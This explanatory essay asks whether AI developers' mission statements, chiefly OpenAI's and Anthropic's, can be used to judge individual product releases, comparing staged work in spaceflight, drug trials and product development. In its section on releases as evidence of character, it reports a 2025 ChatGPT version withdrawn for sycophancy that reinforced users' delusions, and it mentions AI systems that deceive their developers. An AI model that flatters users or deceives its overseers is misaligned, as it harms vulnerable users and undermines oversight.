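# Can an AI developer's mission statement be used to judge its individual products and releases?

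## What AI developers' mission statements say and how they have changed

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems say they exist to benefit humanity. The mission of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits everyone. In 2025 it released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Critics objected that a feed of such videos does nothing for that mission, and OpenAI defended the app partly as a way to pay for its research.

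Who was right depends on whether a mission of that kind can serve as a standard for a single product or release. A release here means making a model, product or feature available to people outside the developer. Some people think that every release must be judged by the mission. Others regard products as stages and think that only the programme can be judged by it, meaning everything a developer does in pursuit of its mission, taken together over time. Still others would set the mission aside and judge products by ordinary standards.

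A mission statement is the short statement of purpose in an organisation's founding documents. It gives a goal but not the means of reaching it. Developers also publish longer, more specific documents that are easily confused with the mission. OpenAI's Charter, from 2018, sets out principles for carrying the mission out. A safety framework sets rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before release, such as extra protection for a model able to help make a biological weapon. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes as the company's strategy for deciding when a model is safe to release. A product policy is narrower and covers what users may do with a product and how the product should respond. It might include a rule against faking videos of a real person. A reviewer can often use a safety framework or product policy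 to reach a yes or a no about a release on the day, but needs much more argument to judge it by the mission alone.

### How the missions differ

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of corporate structures published by the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque (2026) finds "remarkably similar public-minded aspirations" at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She is right that the promised outcome is similar, since each company promises to benefit humanity, but the differences between their missions matter more for judging a product.

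OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, the mission may therefore not cover systems that the company builds and releases on the way to AGI, though where AGI begins is disputed. The mission's goal is a state of the world rather than an activity of the company. OpenAI also says in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", so in principle it could succeed without ever selling anything. The mission sentence doesn't mention safety or products.

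Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no such threshold. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Claude is advanced AI by any reasonable reading, so the commitment covers each new Claude model. The certificate also has some legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The wording has changed once. The blogger Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate promised "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions up to 2024 refer to humanity's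 long-term benefit instead.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the character it wants its models to have, words the mission differently, as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This version makes safety part of the goal. The two versions could lead to different judgments of the same release, because a company might develop a model responsibly by its own standards and still make the world's transition less safe by spurring its rivals on. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) introduces the purpose in the certificate with the words "our charter", though that purpose corresponds to OpenAI's mission and not to OpenAI's Charter. The report divides the purpose into five "pillars", the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The pillars are more definite than benefit to humanity, but they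 still describe outcomes for the world rather than tests for a product.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the broadest mission of the three. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* states the mission as "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which covers both a chatbot and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Only the surrounding text mentions AGI, where it refers to AI "and ultimately" AGI transforming the world. The same page repeats Google's much older mission, to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful". That mission doesn't mention AI or safety, and it is far easier to apply. A good search engine clearly does what the mission describes, whereas the connection between a chatbot and the benefit of humanity is less obvious.

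### OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's wording has drawn the most attention because its nonprofit parent must restate it every year on Form 990, the public return on which tax-exempt organisations in the United States briefly describe their mission or most significant activities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the nine returns for 2016 to 2024 and points out that the tax authority can use the description when it decides whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. Gioino (2026) went through the same filings for the magazine *Fortune* in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The headline overcounts by one, because the nine returns contain six wordings and therefore five changes.

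| Tax years | What the mission is about | Words on safety | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "digital intelligence" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version; OpenAI also wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Same | The passage on community and open sharing goes |
| 2020 | Same | Same | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
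| 2021 | "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits" |
| 2022–2023 | Same | As in 2021, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Minor edits |
| 2024 | "artificial general intelligence" | None | "Humanity" becomes "all of humanity"; the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" goes |

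Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the last of these, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 17 November 2025. Three weeks earlier, the company had made the restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed its business to become a PBC. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and argued in an article carried by Claims Journal that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. He added that it will be hard to hold boards accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it.

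OpenAI (2024) had given its own account of the wording almost a year before that return, in a post on its corporate structure. It dated the rephrasing to 2019, when it first took on investors, and said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It described the mission as requiring progress on capability, safety and positive impact at once.

The timing looks worse than it is, because the short sentence was already in the Charter in 2018, a year before the date OpenAI gives. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, also quotes the same words from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. So for the tax years 2018 to 2023 OpenAI gave the public one mission and the tax authority a longer one, and in the 2024 return it brought the two into line. The word "safely" had not been there from the start either, as Gioino writes.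 It was in the mission statement only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although every earlier return had some reference to safe AI. The 2024 return still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work.

This shows that OpenAI did not remove safety from its purpose in the month after the restructuring, though it does not refute Ebrahim's point about accountability. For judging products, however, the loss of "safely" matters less than the loss of an earlier aim. From 2021 to 2023 the mission included the aim to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology", the only wording in the nine returns that mentions releasing anything. A critic in those years could ask whether a single release was responsible deployment of safe AI. Today a critic has to argue that safety is implicit in "benefits", or look outside the mission. One place to look, which Ebrahim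 lists, is the restructuring agreements, under which the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a release.

### The Charter and the principles of April 2026

OpenAI's Charter has four headings. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's good, and not to help anyone use AI in ways that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Under "long-term safety", it promises to do research to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. "Cooperative orientation" covers work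 with other institutions and the provision of public goods, such as published research.

Most of this concerns AGI, but the pledge on harmful uses covers "AI or AGI", which includes today's products. OpenAI already expected in 2018 that AI would have a broad effect on society before AGI arrived.

On 26 April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a new list of five:

- *Democratization*: resisting the concentration of power, and leaving key decisions about AI to democratic processes and not only to laboratories.
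- *Empowerment*: giving users wide freedom, while minimising both catastrophic and "local" harms.
- *Universal prosperity*: cheap and plentiful AI, with the huge building programme that this requires.
- *Resilience*: working with governments and other companies against new risks, such as engineered pathogens.
- *Adaptability*: changing position as the company learns, and being open about when and why.

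Products are much more central here. Altman writes under empowerment that "we need to build products that enable this", and he presents resilience as an extension of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that the developer and society can learn from each. He also accepts that it is "very fair to critique us on every decision". Instead of the pledge to stop and assist a rival, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

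Altman restates the mission word for word, though some of the press took the principles for a new mission. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, fairly describes a shift in emphasis from the AGI of the future to the social questions of the present, but its headline is wrong. The principles also did not formally replace the Charter. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware attorney general's announcement, in Delaware News (2025), also states that the PBC will use the Charter's principles.

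OpenAI has not explained how the two lists fit together. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) names the five principles as the guide to its work. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the stop-and-assist pledge. A critic who wants to hold a release to OpenAI's principles can therefore choose between two sets, and OpenAI now talks about a different set from the one it promised the attorneys general it would use.

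### Three meanings of "judging by the mission"

Even with the text settled, people who judge a product by a mission may be asking quite different things.

Someone who judges a product by the mission may be asking whether the product itself achieves the mission's goal. Altman made such a claim about ChatGPT in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, counting it among the "most direct fulfillments of our mission we can imagine". The claim needs support, because the mission is about AGI and Altman was praising the benefits of a chatbot. OpenAI gives some support in its 2024 post, which describes the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system" and says that the company's early products began to deliver the benefits before AGI.

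Or they may be asking whether the product helps achieve the mission. Its contribution is how much releasing it changes the chance that the mission succeeds, compared with not releasing it. A product with no great merit of its own can still contribute. OpenAI explains its first product, in 2020, this way. It says it needed to show investors that the technology could earn revenue, and that in the process it learned how different safety in the real world is from safety in the laboratory. Such a contribution is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held the product back.

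Finally, they may be asking whether the product works against the mission's end. This is the easiest standard to meet, and even a pocket calculator would pass, so failing it is serious. The Charter's pledge on harmful uses is a standard of this kind, but applying it requires some view of how much harm is too much. Altman concedes in the same letter that people will not use AI only for good, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

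A product can both help the mission and conflict with it, for example by paying for valuable safety research while injuring its users. Another might do neither. OpenAI itself moves between the meanings in its 2024 return. It lists the free release of o1-mini, a small reasoning model, as making AI's benefits widely available, which is a claim to be achieving the mission's end already. A few lines earlier, it lists early work on the Sora model as a step towards "safe deployment of powerful model capabilities", since outside experts in misinformation and bias had tested it, which is a claim to be helping. So a critic who calls the Sora app trivial and a defender who replies that it pays for research could both be right.

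## The case for holding every release to the mission

Several campaigners and former employees argue that a developer's mission applies to each of its releases. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), coalition member Catherine Bracy accused the company of making deals for autonomous weapons and undermining efforts to keep chatbots safe for children. "Does that sound like the behavior of a public-interest charity to you?" she asked. Bracy was judging OpenAI's current products and contracts by its mission, rather than waiting to see whether AGI benefits anyone.

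### The developers' own invitations

The simplest reason to judge each release by the mission is that the developers have asked for it. When Altman accepted criticism of every decision in April 2026, he added that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Anthropic goes further in its constitution for Claude, which describes Claude as "in many ways a direct embodiment" of its mission because the company does its best with every version to release something "both safe and beneficial for the world". That claim covers each model as well as the series as a whole.

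Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, took up Altman's invitation the next day. Harvey calls the principles a standard "specific enough to evaluate" and applies them to three recent events. Harvey counts the updated Preparedness Framework in OpenAI's favor and the other two events against it. A magazine investigation reported that OpenAI had given a long-term safety team far less computing power than it had promised, and OpenAI failed to alert the police after it banned the ChatGPT account of someone who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. None of these events is a release, so the principles may be specific enough to judge how a company behaves and still give little help in deciding whether it should launch a particular app.

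It is also unclear whether either company offered its mission as the standard. Altman invites criticism without saying what critics should measure, and under "adaptability" he expects the principles to change. Anthropic promises to try, so it can fail without breaking its promise. It then calls commercial success "central to our mission", so a model that mainly earns money would also fit the mission. Anthropic also writes that humanity doesn't need to get everything right so long as it avoids "irrecoverable mistakes", which is a standard for the whole transition to advanced AI.

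The best reply to the claim that a mission has no bearing on individual releases is that AI developers cite their missions when they take credit for releases, as Altman did when he counted ChatGPT among the most direct fulfilments of OpenAI's mission. A company that does this can't then say that the mission is irrelevant to its bad releases. But this argument works only against developers that make such claims, and only while they make them.

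### Reliance on the mission

A developer can withdraw an invitation more easily than a promise that other people have already acted on. If a developer leads people to expect something, and they give up money or opportunities as a result, it owes them more than if it had only announced a plan.

OpenAI's early supporters gave up a good deal for its mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2025), OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit from donors who believed in that mission. In 2017 Altman said that "the only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it had them and its employees sign agreements that its obligation to the Charter always came first, even at the expense of their stakes. At the time, it described itself as committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves".

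Employees gave OpenAI years of work. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. They wrote that OpenAI had regularly used its nonprofit structure to recruit, and that giving up nonprofit control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", Firstpost reports. According to The Decoder, some had declined offers from Google and Anthropic because they expected the nonprofit's oversight to keep development ethical.

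One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose if Musk won. The judge refused to admit the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*).

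Most of this testimony concerns who controls OpenAI rather than what it sells. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there for two years, connects reliance to a product. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay reprinted by DT Next, an Indian news site, she writes that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer", though she does not consider advertising immoral and acknowledges that AI is expensive to run. She also writes that users confided in ChatGPT partly because of what they believed they were talking to.

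Perhaps most employees did not rely on the mission in this way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* interprets this as a choice for a conventional start-up over slow, cautious development, and notes that the company's commercial prospects would make employees' shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI (2025) gave a different account in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that the mission "has remained its North Star" while the structure around it evolved. On that view, OpenAI is still pursuing the goal it promised to pursue.

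The staff's choice in 2023 weakens the claim that OpenAI deceived its workforce as a whole. But a majority of employees can release a company only from what it owes them, not from what it owes donors, users or the colleagues who disagreed. OpenAI's own answer shows that people who relied on its mission can object to a product that works against it, but can't demand that every product advance it. Similarly, donors to a wildlife charity could fairly complain if it sold ivory, but not if it opened a café.

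### Releases as evidence of character

A release is one of the few important decisions by an AI developer that the public can examine, so even someone to whom OpenAI promised nothing has a reason to watch its releases. Nobody can yet observe how a developer will behave once it has AGI, and outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies now. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that they did not think every company would voluntarily share what it knew.

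Insiders also judge how a company will behave in the future by how it behaves now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", Quartz reports. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, they already knew about the risks when they joined, but their trust in the companies and their leaders later changed.

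People who resign are not a fair sample of a company's staff, though colleagues who stay sometimes agree with them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about catastrophe, important staff who stayed publicly endorsed the warning. But Coxon mainly feared the models that the company would train next, so his objection was to the whole programme and would stand even if Anthropic never released those models.

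Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, makes the argument about products in an essay for *The New York Times*, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He writes that if AI companies want people to trust them with far more powerful technology, "they must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today". His main example is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and then withdrew in spring 2025 because it reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, although such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power. Adler adds that harm to users' mental health is visible and measurable, whereas an AI system that deceives its developers may be neither. A company that can't manage the harm to users is therefore unlikely to manage a deceptive system.

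Outsiders can learn more from some releases than from others. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and her co-authors offered a way to tell them apart in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote it mainly for policymakers trying to read the intentions of other governments, but one of its three case studies covers the release of language models. The central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. There are four kinds:

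- *Tying hands*: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs*: paying from the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- *Installment costs*: accepting a price that falls due later, such as continuing checks on a system.
- *Reducible costs*: paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

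Giving up profit for safety is evidence that a developer cares about it, because one that doesn't care will usually avoid the loss. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would publish a statement about safety, reading one should raise the outsider's confidence that this developer is careful from 50% to only 51%. If 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would delay a profitable release, seeing a delay should raise that confidence from 50% to 86%.

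Toner and her co-authors cite Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue to avoid adding to the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a more recent case. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

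Such signals are easy to misread. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some are unintentional, and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. A developer gives up little by holding back a model if it lacks the chips to serve it, and the publicity may even help sales. Anthropic's restraint was also temporary. The newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that later in 2026 the company launched Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a version for general use that does not answer questions on security, biology or chemistry. The delay is therefore a weaker signal than a permanent refusal, though it fits the stated aim of giving defenders a head start. A promise is a weaker signal still if the company can drop it. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it fails to control their risks,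 according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

A defender of the companies might say that conduct at low stakes is a poor guide to conduct at high stakes. A company could skip a test for flattery and still test thoroughly for the ability to design a pathogen, because the second failure could destroy the company and much else. Adler's example partly answers this serious objection, because being careful will probably mean giving up more revenue and losing more ground to rivals as AI improves. A company that skips a ten-dollar check today gives some reason to doubt that it will accept a delay of several months later.

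David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic* quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he describes iterative deployment as trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as systems become more capable. This is a reason to hold every release to the mission however seriously OpenAI takes AGI, because the failures will continue as long as it keeps the method.

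Both replies concern how a company releases a product, including what it tested and how it responded when something went wrong. They give little reason to condemn a product for being trivial. A carefully tested video app would reflect better on a developer's character than a rushed medical tool.

### A mission that excludes nothing

A developer could defend a popular product by saying it benefits people, an unpopular one by saying it teaches the company something, a frivolous one by saying it makes money, and a dangerous one by saying a less careful rival would otherwise release it first. Each defence might be sound, but together they cover almost any product, so nobody can use the mission to predict or object to what the company does.

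不懂经 finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each justify going faster by saying that their competitors are more dangerous, and that each thereby takes on a "moral debt" it promises to make up for with good done later. Anthropic openly makes a similar argument in its constitution, where it describes building a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway.

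But a broad purpose can be useful even if it rarely settles particular choices. A hospital's aim of curing the sick rules out a profitable treatment that makes patients worse, though it does not determine which scanner the hospital should buy. AI developers also have other documents that can rule out releases, above all their safety frameworks, but it is uncertain how much these exclude. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide.

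Developers have sometimes turned down business. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. Adler recounts that OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021, after his team found that a prominent customer's role-playing game was producing sexual stories, some involving children. It is hard to say whether the mission had much to do with that ban, because ordinary concern for users would have led to the same decision. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, saying it had "mitigated" the mental health problems. Adler thinks he gave little evidence for this. If a developer defends its releases by citing its mission, it is fair to ask which profitable release the mission would lead it to refuse.

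### The fallacy of division

The case for judging single releases by the mission would fail if it rested on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that each part of something must have the properties of the whole. A balanced diet can include cake, even though the cake isn't balanced on its own. Similarly, OpenAI's programme could benefit all of humanity even if some of its products benefit hardly anyone. A critic commits the fallacy by arguing that because the programme must benefit humanity, this video app must too.

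Judging every release by the mission can still be defended if each release only has to be consistent with the mission, meaning that releasing it does not make the mission less likely to succeed than withholding it would. A release can meet this standard without achieving the mission or even advancing it.

This weaker demand follows from what it means to pursue an end. If the programme would be more likely to succeed without a certain release, a developer pursuing the mission has a reason to leave it out. The demand doesn't assume that the parts resemble the whole. A balanced diet can include a slice of cake but not a poisonous mushroom, however good the other meals are.

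Holding every release to the mission still takes some care. Releases interact, so a critic may have to judge several together. A video-sharing app might do no harm until a second product makes it easy to fake a politician's voice. Developers also have to decide before they know the outcome, so it is fair to judge them only on what they could have foreseen.

If a release only has to be consistent with the mission, a critic can't object that it is trivial, since a trivial product does roughly nothing to help or hurt the mission. A critic can still object to a release like the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, where OpenAI skipped an easy test for a well-known risk. But harm to some users in 2025 does not by itself make it less likely that AGI will benefit humanity, so the critic also has to show either that OpenAI will carry the same habits into building AGI or that its mission already covers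 the systems people use today.

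## The case for judging the whole programme and treating products as stages

Defenders of AI products often concede that a chatbot or a video app does little for humanity as a whole. They see such a product as an interim system that a developer builds and releases on the way to the AI its mission is about. On this view, the developer has promised that the programme will succeed in the end, so it is a mistake to expect an early product to benefit all of humanity when only the last stage can do that.

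Many worthwhile projects look unimpressive at the start. In 2006 Tesla was preparing to sell an expensive electric sports car, the Roadster, which could do next to nothing for the climate by itself. Musk (2006), in *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan*, explained that the company existed to hasten the move from fossil fuels to solar power and planned to work towards affordable family cars. The sports car would pay for a cheaper car, which would pay for one cheaper still, while Tesla also offered zero-emission electric power. The Roadster was a toy for rich people, but judging it only as that would miss why Tesla made it. Musk published the plan in advance, so others could check Tesla's progress against it. InsideEVs did so nearly seven years later in *Revisiting "The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan"* and counted three of the four steps as done.

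### How products are supposed to help the mission

The simplest way a product can help the mission is by earning money. In a conversation that OpenAI (2025) published just after its restructuring, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, called computing power the biggest bottleneck in AI research and said that OpenAI's safety teams also wished they could run more experiments. Altman defends Sora partly by citing this need for funds. A leading position also brings influence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in the same conversation that whoever releases the most advanced systems will determine how safety standards are set. Anthropic gives both reasons in its constitution for Claude, which says that commercial success lets the company study the most capable models and have more effect on the wider direction of AI.

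A developer can also learn from its products what people want and what causes harm. According to Achiam, OpenAI's researchers value products because people's use of them shows whether a new model is good in practice. He gives the example of the company's reasoning models, which may spend ten minutes on a question before answering. He says nobody designing a chat product would have asked for a longer wait, yet it turned out to be very useful. Altman claims that OpenAI also learns about harm from its releases, and he expects the company to be cautious when it is uncertain and to relax its constraints as evidence comes in.

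Finally, wide access is supposed to help everyone else adapt. Altman believes that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", and that this takes time, so a weaker system released now prepares people for a stronger one later. He also wants as many people as possible to have general-purpose AI, so that a few companies don't hold all the power. By this reasoning, even a trivial app might help, because someone who has made a fake video for fun is perhaps harder to fool with one.

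These are all claims about cause and effect, and any of them could be true of one product and false of the next. Calling a product a stage doesn't show that they are true of it. People in other fields have long worked in stages, and their requirements for accepting something as a stage are a useful comparison.

### Crewed spaceflight

The United States reached the Moon through three programmes, Mercury, Gemini and Apollo. According to NASA's *Project Mercury Overview*, the agency began Mercury with three objectives: to put a crewed spacecraft into orbit, to find out how well a person could function in space, and to bring the person and spacecraft back safely. It also committed to "a progressive and logical test program". The spacecraft had to fly uncrewed first. Since nobody knew how astronauts would react to space, engineers made its critical functions fully automatic and added backups.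 They gave it an escape system to pull the crew away from a failing rocket, and modified the rocket, an existing missile, to detect an approaching failure automatically.

John Glenn orbited the Earth in a Mercury capsule in 1962, and it would have been absurd to call his flight a failure because he had not reached the Moon. This is the most convincing kind of example for the programme view, but the history weakens it slightly, because NASA chose Mercury's objectives before the country had committed to a Moon landing. Kennedy made that commitment on 25 May 1961, according to NASA's *Project Gemini*, twenty days after Alan Shepard had made Mercury's first flight with an astronaut. Mercury succeeded by its own standard and would have done so without Apollo.

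Gemini fits the argument better, because NASA planned it as a stage. The agency announced it in December 1961, after its officials concluded that they needed an intermediate step between Mercury and Apollo. The objectives in NASA's *Gemini Overview* follow from that need. Two astronauts were to stay in space for long periods, meet and dock with another vehicle, manoeuvre the joined craft using the other vehicle's engine, and return to a chosen landing point on land. NASA also wanted to know more about the effects of weightlessness. Apollo's crews would later have to dock in orbit around the Moon to get home, so a Gemini flight that failed to dock would have been bad news for Apollo.

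NASA met all of Gemini's major objectives except touching down on land, which it dropped in 1964. We can tell because NASA had written its objectives down. If it had announced only that Gemini would "advance human spaceflight", nobody could have said afterwards that anything was missing.

The people at risk on these flights were a few professional pilots who had volunteered and knew a lot about rockets. Spaceflight is a weaker model for the power to stop, because NASA both ran the flights and decided whether they were ready. The main outside check was Congress, which could refuse to fund them.

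### Drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally tests it on people in three phases, under federal rules published in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. In phase 1, usually with 20 to 80 people, researchers study what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. "If possible", they also look for early signs that it works. In phase 2 they test whether it works, in no more than several hundred patients, and in phase 3 they weigh its benefits against its risks in up to several thousand. If 40 people take a new cancer drug in phase 1 and nobody's tumour shrinks, the trial has still succeeded if researchers learn which dose is tolerable. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a phase 1 plan, it concentrates on safety, and only in later phases does it assess whether the study is good enough to support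 approval.

So far this supports the defence of interim AI systems, but medicine combines the lower standard for benefit with a strict standard for harm. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical code for medical research, in 1964 and has revised it since. The Declaration states that the purpose of research is to generate knowledge and ultimately to improve health, but that such purposes "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". Its principles hold even in a public health emergency, when a new treatment is urgently needed. Researchers may expose volunteers to some risk, but they may not treat a volunteer's injury as acceptable because the finished drug might save millions.

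The FDA can enforce this from outside the company by ordering a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (IND stands for investigational new drug), the grounds in phase 1 include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and too little information to assess the risk. In later phases, the FDA can also stop a trial if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Exposing people to a drug isn't justified if the study can't answer the question it was meant to answer. The company may not resume the trial until the FDA says it can.

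The rules on money are stricter still. A company may not sell or test-market a drug that is still under investigation, promote it as safe or effective, or prolong a trial once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. To charge trial participants, it needs the FDA's written permission and must show that the drug costs so much that the trial could not otherwise go ahead. It may recover only direct costs such as ingredients and shipping, not general research and development, and an independent accountant must approve the figures. If AI developers worked under these rules, they could not use revenue from an interim system to pay for the next one.

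### Stage-gate product development

Ordinary companies also work in stages, and many use a method that the management scholar Robert Cooper named in 1988. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides the path from idea to launch into five stages: a quick look at the concept, a business case, development, testing and launch. Senior managers meet before each stage, at a "gate", to decide whether to pay for it. The team knows beforehand what it has to bring to the meeting. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which players bet more as they see more of the cards.

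Managers at an early gate ask whether the project is ready for the next stage and still worth pursuing, not whether the product has made a profit, since it doesn't exist yet. Cooper has long separated must-meet criteria, on which a single "no" can end a project, from should-meet criteria, which managers score and add up. Compliance with the company's safety policy is a natural must-meet criterion, while the size of the likely market is a should-meet criterion. Managers can then choose "Go, Kill, Hold, or Recycle", where "Recycle" sends the team back to redo its work. A company that has never killed a project at a gate probably doesn't have gates in Cooper's sense.

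In this process, a mission would count as part of strategic fit. Stage-Gate International, which owns the name, lists strategic fit as one of six criteria, alongside competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, the firm's existing strengths, and financial reward and risk. A product could suit the mission and still fail at a gate because the technology doesn't work.

Cooper's method mainly protects the company's money, so it is a poor guide to what the company owes other people. It does give customers some protection, because the company runs pilots and field trials with a limited number of users before a full launch. As in medicine, more people are exposed to the product as the evidence for it improves.

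### How AI releases compare

In all three fields, people accept a modest early stage because somebody has said beforehand what it is for, it has to pass a test it could fail, somebody can stop the work if it fails, and there is a limit on the harm to people exposed along the way. These reasons have little to do with how great the final goal is. A standard like this, set in advance for one stage and different from the standard for the final result, can be called a stage test.

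AI releases do worst on objectives. Kwon describes OpenAI as a company on "a path of discovery and surprise", where the current project may have been replaced three months later because the science has led elsewhere. He has a point, since nobody in 2017 could have written down the steps that led to ChatGPT. Similarly, Altman says a worry about the language model GPT-2, which he now considers misplaced, led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Some specialists in product development are moving in the same direction. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the Product Development and Management Association, argues that gates should maximise the speed of learning rather than optimise investment decisions, now that AI lets firms test ideas in days instead of months.

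But a developer can set an objective for one release without having a ten-year plan. Researchers write a protocol even before Phase 1 trials, which are about as exploratory as research on people gets. In the week before launching a video app, a developer could write down what it hoped to learn about faked videos, how it would find out, and which results would make it withdraw the app. If it can't name anything it hopes to learn, it shouldn't claim afterwards that it released the app to learn.

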